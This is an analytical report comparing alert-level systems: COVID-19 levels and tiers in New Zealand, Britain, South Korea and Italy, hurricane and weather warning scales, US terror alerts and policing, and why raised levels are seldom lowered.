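A famine classification under the IPC doesn't oblige anyone to act. During COVID-19, many governments wrote the response to each alert level into law, so a change of level could close a city's pubs or keep five million people at home. New Zealand eliminated the virus for long periods while England's tiers only slowed its second wave, but the levels themselves account for only part of that difference.

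### New Zealand's four levels

Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern announced New Zealand's alert levels on 21 March 2020 and put the country at level 2 the same day. Two days later, when the country had 102 known cases and no deaths, she moved it to level 3 and gave people 48 hours to prepare for level 4.

| Level | Main rules |
|---|---|
| 4 (lockdown) | Stay at home except for essential work, food, medical care and local exercise; schools and non-essential businesses close |
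| 3 (restrict) | Stay at home except for work, school and local recreation; businesses trade without customers on the premises |
| 2 (reduce) | Schools and businesses open with distancing; gatherings limited, usually to 100 people |
| 1 (prepare) | No limits on gatherings; border controls, testing and contact tracing continue |

The Cabinet chose the level after hearing from the Director-General of Health, the country's most senior health official. In April 2020 it settled on eight factors to consider, none of which had a numerical threshold. Four concerned health: the trend in transmission, the capacity to test and trace, the strength of border and quarantine measures, and the capacity of the health system. The other four were the effects on the economy and society, the effects on people at particular risk, public attitudes, and whether officials could enforce the rules.

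New Zealand therefore bound the response tightly to the level but left ministers free to choose the level. (The High Court later ruled that the government had ordered people to stay at home for the first nine days without legal authority, though it considered the measure justified.)

| Date | Main moves |
|---|---|
| 25 March 2020 | Whole country to level 4 |
| 27 April – 8 June 2020 | Down in steps to level 1 |
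| 12 August 2020 | Auckland to level 3, the rest to level 2 |
| February – March 2021 | Auckland to level 3 twice, for three days and then seven |
| 17 August 2021 | Whole country to level 4 |
| 21 September 2021 | Auckland to level 3; the rest already at level 2 |
| 2 December 2021 | Traffic lights replace the levels |

When level 1 began in June 2020, New Zealand had recorded about 1,500 cases and 22 deaths, and had no known active cases. The August outbreak in Auckland reached 179 cases before it ended. By the end of the year, 25 of the country's five million people had died of COVID-19.

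In August 2021 the government locked down the whole country after finding a single case of the more contagious Delta variant. This time the virus kept spreading, even though Auckland spent five weeks at level 4 and ten more at level 3, and in October Ardern began to move away from elimination. The traffic light system (red, orange and green) was designed for living with some infection. Ministers chose the colour mainly by vaccination and the strain on hospitals, and people who could prove they were vaccinated could use restaurants and gyms even at red. Nearly 2,000 people had died by the time the government dropped the system in September 2022, most of them after the Omicron variant arrived.

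In the first report of its two-phase inquiry, a Royal Commission called the alert levels a "world-leading and innovative communication and policy tool" (Te Ao Māori News, 2024). According to 1News (2024), the commission found that hospital admissions peaked at around half the British and American rates, and that few people died of COVID-19 in care homes. But it linked the pandemic and its compulsory measures to a loss of trust that could make the next response harder. The Spinoff adds that caution about hospital capacity led to avoidable delays in other care, including childhood vaccination, cancer screening and planned surgery.

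The second report, the NZ Royal Commission's *Whitiki Aotearoa* (2026), came from new commissioners with a broader remit. RNZ's *Covid-19 response inquiry finds government's response effective but late, poorly communicated* (2026) reports that they found the approach was largely balanced, but that the shift away from elimination was "far from smooth" and kept Auckland locked down longer than necessary. The current health minister, Simeon Brown, was harsher, saying in Scoop's *COVID-19 Inquiry Released* that restrictions had gone too far. Chris Hipkins, who had been the minister for COVID-19, told Shepparton News, "We lost the room in Auckland." Ardern and her finance minister accepted the overall findings of both reports, according to Gabel (2026).

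The four levels were well designed for eliminating an outbreak, because each had a clear purpose and the level could be lowered once no more cases were found. After elimination failed, Auckland residents still knew which rules applied but not what would end them. The second report recommends that a future government describe elimination as temporary from the start, according to Science Media Centre's *Covid inquiry phase two*.

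### Four British schemes

Britain had several sets of levels running at once.

| Scheme | Began | Levels | What a level bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK alert level | May 2020 | 1–5 | Nothing directly |
| English tiers | 14 October 2020 | 1–3, with a fourth from 20 December | Legal limits on meeting and on businesses, area by area |
| Scottish levels | 2 November 2020 | 0–4 | Similar limits, by council area |
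| Welsh alert levels | December 2020 | 1–4 | Similar limits, normally for all of Wales |

On 21 December 2020 the UK alert level was 4, London was in tier 4 and Wales was at alert level 4. The UK level described the epidemic, while London's tier and Wales's level each had their own set of rules.

Prime Minister Boris Johnson introduced the UK alert level with a slide that read "COVID Alert Level = R + number of infections". R is the average number of people each infected person infects, so the epidemic grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. Taken literally, the formula is useless because R barely affects the total. With 100,000 infections, doubling R from 0.9 would turn a shrinking epidemic into a growing one but raise the total by less than one. In practice, the chief medical officers of the four nations agreed on the level using written definitions, and the definition of the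 highest level referred to a risk of health services being overwhelmed. Ministers did not treat the level as binding, and began reopening English primary schools on 1 June, when it was still 4, the second highest.

The English tiers did have legal force. The table combines the October rules with those in the government's *COVID-19 Winter Plan* of November 2020. For the October rules, it draws on *Association of tiered restrictions and a second lockdown with COVID-19 deaths* (Davies, Barnard and colleagues, 2021) and later evaluations.

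| Tier | October 2020 | December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (medium) | Groups of up to six; pubs and restaurants close at 10pm | Groups of up to six; last orders at 10pm, closing at 11pm |
| 2 (high) | Also no mixing between households indoors | Also no alcohol without a substantial meal |
| 3 (very high) | Also no mixing in private gardens; pubs close unless they serve substantial meals | Also pubs and restaurants close except for takeaway |
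| 4 (stay at home) | Did not exist | Stay at home; non-essential shops close |

For the December tiers, the government listed five factors it would consider: cases in all age groups, cases among people over 60, how fast cases were changing, the share of tests that were positive, and pressure on the health service. It set no thresholds for them. Ministers then put about 99% of England's population in tier 2 or 3. They created tier 4 within three weeks, when they learned how fast the Alpha variant was spreading in the southeast. A national lockdown replaced the tiers in early January.

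### The price of tier 3

In October ministers had negotiated with local leaders before moving an area into tier 3, because closing pubs would put people out of work and some of the extra rules were open to discussion. Liverpool's leaders agreed quickly, but Greater Manchester's did not. Its mayor, Andy Burnham, objected that the area had already been under extra restrictions since July, and that workers whose employers had to close would receive only two thirds of their pay.

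Greater Manchester's leaders lowered their request for support from £90 million to £65 million, and ministers offered £60 million. The talks collapsed on 20 October over the £5 million difference, less than £2 for each of the area's 2.8 million residents. Johnson imposed tier 3 from 23 October, nine days after Liverpool entered it.

Burnham later told the UK's public inquiry that ministers had "decided to make an example of us", openDemocracy reports. He also pointed to evidence that they had planned lighter restrictions for Lancashire because its leaders were more cooperative. If so, an area's tier depended partly on how well negotiations went, and two places with the same level of infection could have faced different rules.

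The government could have avoided most of this by setting the compensation beforehand. When it locked down all of England on 5 November, it paid 80% of wages to employees who could not work and gave every area the same £20 per resident to support businesses. If those terms had been in place in October, Greater Manchester would have had much less to bargain over.

### How much each tier reduced transmission

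Davies and colleagues estimated the effect of the October tiers within weeks, too soon to measure it from deaths and hospital admissions. Instead, they used phone location data to see how much less people moved around, and a survey of daily contacts to estimate what this meant for transmission. They put the results into a model of the epidemic in England and estimated that tier 2 reduced R by 2% and tier 3 by 10%.

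In *Modelling the impact of the tier system on SARS-CoV-2 transmission*, Laydon, Mishra and colleagues (2021) estimated R each week in 310 local authority areas, using cases, deaths and blood surveys instead of movement data. They separated the effect of the tiers from a national trend whose strength could vary by area. Because the October tiers had lasted only three weeks, they also matched earlier local rules, back to July, to the tiers they most resembled. They found no added effect for tier 1, a 6% reduction in R for tier 2 and a 23% reduction for tier 3.

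The two estimates for tier 3 imply very different numbers of infections. Suppose that R is 1.3, the average that Laydon and colleagues found just before the tiers began, and that each round of infection takes five days. If R stayed at 1.3, 100 infections a day would become about 435 after four weeks. A 10% reduction in R would limit the rise to about 240, so hospital demand would still more than double. A 23% reduction would hold infections at about 100.

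Two later evaluations compared tier 3 directly with tier 2. *Evaluating the impacts of tiered restrictions introduced in England* (Zhang, Owen and colleagues, 2022) compared reported infections, adjusted for how many infections testing missed. *Impact of tiered restrictions in December 2020 on COVID-19 hospitalisations in England* (Zhang, Hungerford and colleagues, 2025) compared hospital admissions.

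| Period | Effect of tier 3 compared with tier 2 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020, infections over four weeks | 14% fewer | 10–19% |
| December 2020, infections over four weeks | 20% fewer | 13–29% |
| December 2020 – February 2021, hospital admissions | 17% fewer | 13–21% |

The last figure amounts to about 8,200 fewer admissions among 23 million people. It is the most useful of the three for judging the December tiers because it depends less on testing.

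The 14% in the 2022 evaluation is a reduction in infections over a month, while the 10% that Davies and colleagues found is a reduction in R, which compounds with every round of infection. The two are therefore not directly comparable, although the evaluation describes them as similar. If a round again takes five days, and the effect takes a week to appear in test results, the difference between tiers 2 and 3 in Davies and colleagues' estimates would mean about 12% fewer infections over four weeks in an otherwise steady epidemic. Laydon and colleagues' estimates would mean about 24% fewer. The evaluation's October result of 14% is closer to the lower estimate, but it may be somewhat too low because 22% of the tier 2 neighbourhoods later moved to tier 3 and stayed in the comparison group.

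Even the lower estimate implies that the tiers saved many lives. Davies and colleagues projected 58,500 deaths in England between October 2020 and March 2021 without tiers or a lockdown, and 48,600 with tiers. Adding a four-week lockdown as strict as the Welsh one, with schools open, lowered the projection to 36,800. The lockdown also reduced the projected average time in tier 3 from four weeks to about half a week, and the total time in tier 2, tier 3 or lockdown from about 15 weeks to about 13.

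These projections were too optimistic about the lockdown. In late November, Davies and colleagues estimated that England's lockdown had reduced R by 22%, compared with the 32% they had expected from the Welsh example. They had also made the projections before anyone knew about Alpha. A tier that holds R at 1.0 will leave it at 1.5 if a new variant spreads 50% more easily, and the tier's rules don't adjust for that.

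### Why comparing areas is difficult

Ministers put areas in tier 3 because infection rates there were high. In the four weeks before the October tiers began, areas that entered tier 3 had 723 infections a week per 100,000 people, compared with 307 in areas that entered tier 2. A simple comparison of the tiers would therefore make tier 3 appear to cause infections.

Comparing each area with its own past can instead exaggerate the effect of the tiers. People who see neighbours falling ill may cancel visits whatever the law requires, so infections can start to slow just as the government acts. Laydon and colleagues found that transmission was already declining from late September, before the tiers began on 14 October. Average R fell from 1.3 the day before the tiers began to 1.1 two weeks later, and attributing all of that fall to the tiers would overstate their effect. Tier 1 had little to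 add because the ban on groups of more than six had already applied nationally for a month, so the result for tier 1 does not show that limiting groups to six was useless.

Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by building a *synthetic control*, a weighted mixture of tier 2 neighbourhoods that resembled the tier 3 ones. They matched infections in each of the four weeks before the change, as well as poverty, age, population density and other characteristics. The method suits England's tiers because ministers assigned whole local authorities to tiers, so a badly affected neighbourhood in an otherwise healthy district could be in tier 2 and provide a fair comparison for similar neighbourhoods in tier 3.

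Such matching can't remove every difference. Residents of a tier 3 area may drive to a pub in a tier 2 area and spread the virus there, which would make tier 3 look better than it was. When the 2022 evaluation left out tier 2 neighbourhoods within 20 kilometres of a tier 3 area, the estimated effects were smaller and less certain, though the estimates for hospital admissions barely changed. Liverpool was also running a mass testing programme, so the 2025 evaluation excluded the city and other places with a lot of rapid testing.

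Laydon and colleagues call their estimates associations rather than causal effects. Their model also assumed that a tier could not increase transmission. Davies and colleagues used phone data, which miss precautions that don't reduce movement, such as meeting a friend outdoors instead of in a kitchen. This could be one reason their estimates were lower.

None of the comparisons between tiers 2 and 3 measures the value of having tiers at all. That would require a comparison with similar places without tiers, and from 14 October every part of England was in a tier.

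### The UK inquiry's verdict

In November 2025, Heather Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, described the tier system as "unlikely to be effective" in her statement on the inquiry's *Module 2 Report*. The *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* criticises ministers for imposing weak restrictions in England despite warnings. It concludes that a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in late September or early October 2020 could have shortened the November lockdown, or perhaps made it unnecessary.

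Tier 3 did reduce infections and admissions, so the evidence supports a slightly milder judgement than the inquiry's. But the inquiry has good evidence for saying that the tiers were too weak to stop the second wave. On 4 November, R was below 1 in only 29% of the areas that Laydon and colleagues studied. They estimated that putting every area in tier 3 would have raised this to 93%, though that figure relies on the higher estimate of tier 3's effect.

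The case for an earlier lockdown is less simple than the inquiry's summary implies. Davies and colleagues projected that locking down earlier would have meant fewer deaths by the end of January but more by the end of March, because fewer people would have had immunity when the virus returned. They found that the best time for a single four-week lockdown was early to mid-November, about when England had one. However, they assumed that the government would only return to tiers afterwards, and noted that it would probably have intervened again. Their model also underestimated the benefit of postponing infections, because vaccination began in December.

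The inquiry uses Scotland as its example of local measures that worked. It credits strict, targeted restrictions, introduced quickly in the autumn, with slowing the growth in cases enough to avoid a nationwide lockdown at that stage. But Scotland had banned most household visits in September and closed pubs across its central belt on 9 October, more than three weeks before its five levels began. The early gains came from acting promptly, and the levels later gave these measures a structure.

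Wales had no system of alert levels that autumn and used a single two-week "firebreak" from 23 October. Hallett's inquiry found that advisers had already called for more restrictions on 5 October, so governments can act late whether or not they use alert levels. The inquiry also concluded that localised rules and differences between the four nations made it hard for people to know which rules applied to them.

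### South Korea's top step

South Korea published numerical thresholds, but officials repeatedly avoided imposing the restrictions tied to them. Its first scale, in June 2020, had three levels, the highest meant for 100 to 200 or more new cases a day and rapid growth. In late August, daily cases passed 400. Level 3 would have closed much of the economy, so the government created "level 2.5" for the Seoul area, which limited restaurants to takeaway in the late evening.

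In November officials revised the scale to five levels (1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3) and raised the threshold for level 3 to a weekly average of 800 to 1,000 cases a day. When the average reached that range in December, the government stayed at level 2.5 in the Seoul area and added a ban on private gatherings of five or more, which was stricter than the limit in level 3. Cases fell in January.

This was arguably good policy. The government picked the measure it thought most useful and kept many small businesses open. But it failed as an alert system, because a shop owner who had read the thresholds would have prepared for a closure that never came. Since one level bundled cheap measures with very expensive ones, officials who wanted only some of them had to bypass the alert levels.

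A third alert system, introduced in July 2021, had four levels with thresholds based on population. The government put the Seoul area at level 4, the highest, almost immediately. This level was milder than the earlier top levels, with restaurants open into the evening and gatherings limited to two people after 6pm. The Seoul area stayed at level 4 while national cases rose from over 1,000 a day in July to more than 3,000 in late September.

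### Italy's coloured regions

Italy's alert levels followed its indicators more closely. From 6 November 2020 it classified regions as yellow, orange or red, using weekly estimates of R and a risk assessment based on 21 indicators. The health minister signed the orders, and a region normally had to spend two weeks in a colour before moving to a less strict one. In yellow regions, bars closed at 6pm. In orange regions, restaurants closed except for takeaway, and people could not leave their municipality without good reason. In red regions, most shops closed and people had to stay at home.

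An Italian evaluation found that R fell below 1 in 85 of the country's 107 provinces after the colour system began. R averaged 0.95–1.02 in yellow areas, 0.80–0.93 in orange and 0.74–0.83 in red. The 2025 English evaluation cites the Italian estimate that the system prevented about 36% of hospital admissions between 6 and 25 November. England's 17% measures only the step from tier 2 to tier 3, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, Italy's orange rules were much stricter than England's tier 2, so one would expect a larger effect in Italy.

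Binding the colour to a calculation meant that data errors could give a region the wrong colour. In January 2021 Lombardy, a region of ten million people, spent a week in red because of errors in the data on patients with symptoms. The regional government and the national health institute blamed each other. In England, ministers weighed several indicators without a formula, so a similar mistake would have been less likely to close a region by itself, but also much harder for outsiders to detect.

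### Early action, borders and geography

By the end of 2020, COVID-19 had killed about 5 people per million in New Zealand, 18 in South Korea, 1,100 in the United Kingdom and 1,240 in Italy. All four countries had some form of alert levels. Italy's colour-coded levels seem to have worked better than England's tiers, but Italy had more deaths per person than the United Kingdom, largely because its first wave came before anyone had a tiered system.

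New Zealand closed its border to most foreigners on 19 March 2020, six days before level 4, and from April put everyone who arrived into supervised quarantine. Level 4 eliminated the hundreds of infections already in the country, which closing the border could not do. Border controls then kept the virus out while people lived at level 1, with almost no restrictions. Suppose ten infected travellers arrive each week and each has a one in five chance of starting an outbreak. Without quarantine, the country faces about 100 outbreaks a year. If quarantine stops 99% of the infections, it faces about one a year, few enough that it can respond to each with a strict local lockdown.

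A remote country with few arrivals could control its border more easily, but being an island was not enough. Genetic studies traced the first wave in Britain, also an island, to more than 1,000 separate introductions of the virus. Taiwan relied on early border checks, quarantine and contact tracing, and recorded only seven deaths in 2020 without a general lockdown. South Korea also had a strong tracing system, built after an outbreak of another coronavirus in 2015, which kept its numbers low enough for officials to debate half-steps between alert levels.

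The Delta outbreak is a cleaner test of New Zealand's levels because the geography, border rules and legal restrictions were much the same as in 2020. Level 4 had led to the elimination of the original virus. During the Delta outbreak it saved lives by holding infections down while people got vaccinated, but it did not clear the virus from Auckland, so the success of 2020 depended on the virus as well as the levels.

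Timing is the hardest factor to separate from the level, because New Zealand acted early by declaring its highest level. It had about 200 cases and no deaths when it entered level 4, whereas the UK had recorded more than 300 deaths when it locked down two days earlier. The UK inquiry cites modelling that suggests locking down a week sooner would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave. In February 2026 the head of the statistics regulator wrote to the inquiry about how it had presented this part of its work, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Module Reports* page. Knock et al., in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, likewise estimate that locking down a week earlier would have roughly halved England's deaths. For the following winter, Davies and colleagues projected that the tiers would reduce deaths by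 about 17% over six months.

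## Do people act on the level they are given?

An alert level only helps if the people who hear it change what they do. Defenders of simple scales think one number or colour is about all most people will take in during an emergency. Chris Davis, a hurricane specialist, told Eos that a replacement for the wind categories would have to be just as easy to understand, and that extra data are useless to people who don't know where to look for or how to interpret them. Critics reply that people understand the number but draw the wrong conclusion from it. The evidence differs for the public, who mostly decide what to do after hearing the level, and for institutions such as police forces, which may have decided beforehand.

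### Two descriptions of the same hurricane

Mol, Bloemendaal and colleagues (2025), in *An experimental test of risk perceptions under a new hurricane classification system*, compared the wind categories with the Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale, which also includes surge and rain. In autumn 2024 they showed 4,000 residents of American coastal states warnings about ten invented hurricanes, choosing at random which scale each person saw. Both groups read the same figures for wind, surge and rain, but the severity-scale group also saw a category for each hazard. Hurricane Nu, for example, with winds of 85 miles an hour, a 10-foot surge and 31 inches of rain, was Category 1 on the wind scale and Category 5 on the severity scale.

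| Average result | Wind scale | Severity scale |
|---|---|---|
| Main hazard named correctly, out of 10 storms | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Intention to leave (1–5), four storms rated at least two categories higher on the severity scale | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Intention to leave (1–5), two storms rated the same on both scales | 3.1 | 2.7 |

The severity scale made people much better at naming the main hazard, though neither group did well. Answering "wind" for all ten storms would have scored 2, which is higher than the wind-scale group's average. Scores were low partly because only one answer counted as correct, even when two hazards were equally severe. More flexible marking doubled the overall average, and the severity-scale group still scored higher.

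The effect on evacuation was smaller. Even when the wind category understated the danger, people who saw it were strongly inclined to leave, presumably because they could also read that a 20-foot surge was coming. We therefore can't learn much from the experiment about people who hear only "Category 1" on the radio, for whom the choice of scale might matter more.

When the two scales gave a storm the same category, the severity scale made people less willing to leave, and this drop was about twice as large as the gain for the more dangerous storms. Mol and colleagues suggest that an 8-foot surge sounds frightening until a warning labels it Category 2. They conclude that people make more appropriate decisions with the severity scale. This is well supported for recognising the hazard, but for evacuation it holds only if fewer people should leave ahead of a Category 2 or 3 storm, which depends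 on where they live and how sturdy their homes are.

### What makes people leave

It is easier to say you would evacuate than to do it. Huang, Lindell and Prater (2016) pooled 38 studies of responses to real hurricanes and 11 of responses to hypothetical ones in *Who Leaves and Who Stays?*. They found effects of similar size for 10 of the 17 influences on evacuation they could compare, so hypothetical experiments are a useful but imperfect guide to what people do.

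Across these studies, people were consistently more likely to evacuate if officials told them to, if they lived in a mobile home or a risk area, if they saw the weather worsening or their neighbours leaving, or if they expected severe harm to themselves. Most of these factors are local, so a single category for the whole storm doesn't reflect them.

Some people do use the category as a rule for when to leave, however. In Guzzo's *USF professor leads push for hurricane scale to include storm surge*, Jennifer Collins, who worked on the 2025 experiment, says that people frequently decide whether to evacuate based on the category. Mol and colleagues describe an earlier survey about Hurricane Sally, in which several people told Collins's team that they usually left only for Category 3 and above. That rule ignored rain, and Sally, which was Category 2 when it came ashore in 2020, brought around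 30 inches of it. Many of those surveyed said the rain had surprised them.

### What a colour means to people

The Met Office publishes the grid of likelihood and impact behind each British weather warning, but news reports and its own app typically show only the colour. *The effect of likelihood and impact information on public response* (Taylor, Summers and colleagues, 2023) tested how the extra information affects people's responses. The study showed wind warnings to 550 residents of London and of Yorkshire and the Humber. One group saw only colours, another also read a description of the likelihood and impact, and a third saw the description and the grid. The table gives average ratings out of 100 for the first two groups.

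| Warning | Perceived likelihood | Perceived severity | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow, colour only | 51 | 46 | 44 |
| Amber, colour only | 58 | 54 | 54 |
| Red, colour only | 73 | 71 | 71 |
| Amber, described as likely with medium impact | 60 | 56 | 51 |
| Amber, described as unlikely with high impact | 51 | 52 | 46 |
| Red, described as likely with high impact | 76 | 75 | 71 |

On average, people ranked the colours correctly and were more willing to take precautions at higher levels, which supports the defenders of simple scales. But 26% of those who saw only colours were more concerned by yellow than by amber, and 12% were more concerned by yellow than by red. Some of these answers were probably careless, but carelessness alone would not explain why people confused yellow with amber more than twice as often as with red.

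The Met Office treats a likely, medium-impact storm and an unlikely, high-impact one as equally serious, so both can be amber. People who read the descriptions were less worried about the unlikely storm, and only about as worried as the colour-only group was about a yellow warning. They even rated its impact as slightly less severe than that of the medium-impact storm, apparently because the low probability affected their judgement of the damage. Adding the grid to the descriptions raised concern about both amber storms by 8 to 10 points. For red warnings, neither the descriptions nor the grid made a significant difference.

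A forecaster who wants people to prepare for an unlikely disaster therefore faces a trade-off. The colour alone causes more concern than an honest description in words, but people who don't know the disaster was unlikely may feel misled if it doesn't happen.

### Warnings that describe the damage

Forecasters have widely assumed that people respond better to "expect falling branches and delayed trains" than to a wind speed. Experiments using hypothetical scenarios give this some support. *Effects of impact-based warnings and behavioural recommendations for extreme weather events* (Weyrich, Scolobig and colleagues, 2018) compared a standard thunderstorm warning with versions that added expected impacts, advice or both. Participants imagined that they were hiking in the Swiss mountains, and those who read about impacts were more likely to change their plans.

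Potter, Kreft and colleagues (*The influence of impact-based severe weather warnings on risk perceptions*, 2018) gave half of 1,364 people in New Zealand a conventional warning of strong winds and the other half a warning about impacts. The second group saw the storm as more threatening, but the groups did not differ significantly in many of the precautions they intended to take.

*Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* (Weyrich, Scolobig and colleagues, 2020) reports the best test, which used real storms in the winter of 2018–19. A Swiss weather app randomly sent users either its standard wind warning or one that also listed impacts such as traffic disruption and falling branches. Both versions linked to a survey. Weyrich and colleagues analysed 2,615 responses and concentrated on the 1,426 people who said the warning affected their safety or routine. About 61%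 of these people had already adapted or cancelled their activities, and only 9% planned no change. Listing the impacts made no difference to how they behaved.

People responded more when the warning level was higher and when the storm was close or had already arrived. Weyrich and colleagues infer that fear drives decisions in a real emergency and that a standard warning is enough to cause that fear. That may be right, but they could not randomise the level or the timing. Severe warnings came with stronger winds, and people who opened the app during a storm could see the storm for themselves. The level and the timing each explained only 1–2% of the variation in behaviour.

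The trial is good evidence that adding a few words has little effect, but weaker evidence against impact warnings in general. Both versions already included advice such as "avoid forests", so readers could guess what the wind might do. There were also no warnings that winter at the app's highest level, where impacts are least familiar and a description might help most.

The app trial also gives a rough idea of how well people keep track of the warning level they are given. Weyrich and colleagues excluded 611 people, nearly a fifth of those who completed the survey, because they apparently reported the wrong level. Some had probably received several warnings for different places, or one that had since changed. The participants had all chosen to install a weather app, so the general public might do worse.

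### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Officials often worry that each false alarm will make people less likely to obey the next evacuation order. In 1996, officials ordered evacuations on the South Carolina coast for Hurricane Bertha in July and for Hurricane Fran in September, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. In *Crying Wolf*, Dow and Cutter (1998) surveyed residents and found that the false alarm for Bertha had little influence on whether they left for Fran.

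Evidence from tornadoes, however, suggests that false alarms may make people less likely to act on warnings. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, estimated that an American tornado killed 12–29% more people where the share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher. The effect is too large to dismiss, even though they could not observe whether individuals had ignored a warning, and areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways.

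One possible reason for the difference is that people can watch on television as a hurricane turns away and see that the danger was real, while a tornado warning often ends without anything visible happening. If so, explaining a false alarm afterwards might preserve some trust, as the task force on the American colour code had hoped.

In the 2025 hurricane experiment, people who had lived through a hurricane were less inclined to evacuate, but those who had only had a near miss were not. Mol and colleagues point out that experienced residents may have regretted leaving, which would be a reaction to a false alarm, or may have stayed home safely, which would not.

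Even where false alarms do reduce compliance, officials should not necessarily raise their threshold. In the invented city, the low threshold gave warning of nine in ten dangerous situations and the high threshold six in ten. Suppose that 60% of people take precautions when the city uses the high threshold. The share protected in a dangerous situation is then

$$0.6 \times 0.6 = 36\%$$

The city protects more people with the low threshold as long as compliance stays above 40%, since 0.9 × 0.4 is also 36%. Leaving aside what the precautions cost, compliance would have to fall by a third before the extra warnings did more harm than good.

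### Terror alerts and public opinion

Pollsters were often interviewing people when the American terror alert level happened to change, which created a natural experiment. *The Threat of Terrorism, Presidential Approval, and the 2004 Election* (Davis and Silver, 2004) compared people interviewed before an alert with others interviewed in the six days after it. In data from five surveys, the share who were somewhat or very concerned about another attack rose by about five percentage points, then returned to its earlier level by the seventh day. An orange alert lasting three weeks would therefore have had little effect on public concern after the first week.

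Davis and Silver found no sign that people had tired of false alarms by 2004. The last two alerts they measured had especially large effects on concern, possibly because people were calmer beforehand. But the surveys could not show whether anyone had taken a precaution. The clearest public reaction came in February 2003, when Americans rushed to buy duct tape and plastic sheeting to seal their windows. Officials had recommended those supplies, so people were probably responding to the advice at least as much as to the alert level.

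Critics suspected that the government used alerts to make the president more popular. Robb Willer, a sociologist then at Cornell University, compared 26 federal warnings with 131 Gallup polls taken between February 2001 and May 2004, according to *Government terrorist warnings boost President Bush’s approval ratings, a Cornell sociologist finds* (2004), a university press release copied on the blog Technology Job Is No Excuse. The New York Sun's *Election Desk* reports that approval rose by nearly three points on average after a warning. Approval of President Bush's handling of the economy also rose, which suggests that people were rallying to the president in general rather than judging him on security.

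Davis and Silver looked for the same effect and found none, except in March 2003, when the level rose as Bush gave Saddam Hussein an ultimatum and invaded Iraq. They covered far fewer warnings than Willer, so they could have missed a small effect. Willer could have found an effect that the warnings didn't cause, because the events that prompt a warning can also move the polls.

An experiment can separate the effect of a warning from the effects of the events around it. In *The Threat of Terrorism and Support for the 2008 Presidential Candidates*, Willer and Adams (2008) randomly assigned about half of 1,282 Americans to read an article about an imminent attack. Those who read it became more concerned about homeland security. Their choice between John McCain and Barack Obama did not change overall, although support for McCain, the candidate of President Bush's party, fell among moderates.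 By 2008, a politician could not count on gaining support from a warning.

### What the police did

The best evidence that an institution acted on a level comes from crime figures. *Using Terror Alert Levels to Estimate the Effect of Police on Crime* (Klick and Tabarrok, 2005) studied daily crime in Washington over 506 days from March 2002, during which the national alert level rose to orange four times. The city's police had announced that they added patrols and switched on a camera network during high alerts. Officers also told Klick and Tabarrok unofficially that the department replaced three eight-hour shifts a day with two twelve-hour ones, which would put 50% more police on duty at any moment, but the department would not confirm this.

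The city had about seven fewer crimes on each orange day, a fall of 6.6%. In the police district that contains the National Mall, the White House and Congress, where one would expect most of the extra officers, crime fell by about 15%. Thefts of and from cars there fell by 43%, but violent crime did not change. More patrols would produce this pattern, since an officer on the street can deter a car thief but is unlikely to prevent a killing inside a home.

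Fewer tourists might also have meant fewer victims. But Klick and Tabarrok found that midday journeys on the city's underground railway fell by less than 3%, from 116,000 to 113,000, and that burglaries, which rarely involve tourists, fell as well. The small number of alerts is a harder problem. There were only four, and 31 of the 65 orange days came during one that began just before the invasion of Iraq. The war could have changed policing and street life in Washington even if the level had stayed at yellow.

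Klick and Tabarrok studied whether police reduce crime, and used the alerts only as a source of sudden changes in police numbers. Their results are good evidence that a police force deployed more officers each time the alert level rose, without being legally required to. The results can't show whether the extra officers made a terrorist attack less likely, or whether a confidential phone call would have produced the same response as a colour-coded alert.

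The case for alert levels is better supported for institutions with written plans than for the public. A police department can decide in advance that orange means twelve-hour shifts, so a duty officer can act on the level alone. Airlines similarly use volcano colour codes to reroute flights. Most households have no such plan, so a level is mainly a signal to pay attention, and what they do next depends on local instructions and what they can see outside.

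American cities spent very different sums on the same orange alert, which suggests that even institutions that respond promptly may not respond proportionately. A fairer test of alert levels would be to give some police forces a colour and others a short written description of the same threat, then compare how quickly they acted and whether neighbouring forces made compatible choices.

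## Why levels rise more easily than they fall

Alert systems often have a *ratchet*: their levels go up readily and seldom come down. Officials have kept some raised levels in force for years, although American concern about terrorism returned to normal within a week of an alert. The task force that reviewed the American colour code in 2009 considered the ratchet one of the system's central flaws. It asked for "escalators" that "run both ways", according to the findings reproduced by Security Debrief. FEDweek, a publication for federal employees, pointed out that year that the national colour had never fallen to green or blue, so yellow was in effect the lowest level.

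### Blame for lowering a level

Suppose the chance of an attack in the next six months is 5% at the lower level. Keeping the level high requires extra guards, who cost £20 million and prevent one attack in five, reducing the chance to 4%. An attack would do £500 million of damage.

The official who sets the level has other consequences to consider. An attack soon after the official lowered it would bring 100 units of blame, while an attack when it was high would bring only 10. Keeping it high brings 1 unit of complaints about the expense.

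| | Lower the level | Keep it high |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost to the public | 5% × £500m = £25m | £20m + 4% × £500m = £40m |
| Expected blame for the official | 5% × 100 = 5 | 1 + 4% × 10 = 1.4 |

The public would be £15 million better off with the lower level, but the official is safer keeping it high. With these figures, lowering the level benefits the public whenever the chance of an attack is under 20%, but benefits the official only when that chance is under about 1.1%.

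Failing to raise a level usually brings less blame than lowering one, because critics have no decision to point to. If an attack brought 30 units of blame when the level had always been low, the official would raise the level once the chance of an attack passed about 4.5%. The official would not lower it again until the chance fell to 1.1%, even though nobody had planned a gap between the two thresholds.

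Britain's Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC) has twice lowered its threat level shortly before an attack. It did so in 2005, six weeks before the London bombings, and again on 4 November 2019, when it moved from severe to substantial (Counter Terrorism Policing, *Terrorism threat level lowered to Substantial*, 2019). Twenty-five days later, a man stabbed two people to death near London Bridge. JTAC kept the level at substantial for almost another year, so a body independent of ministers can evidently resist some of this pressure.

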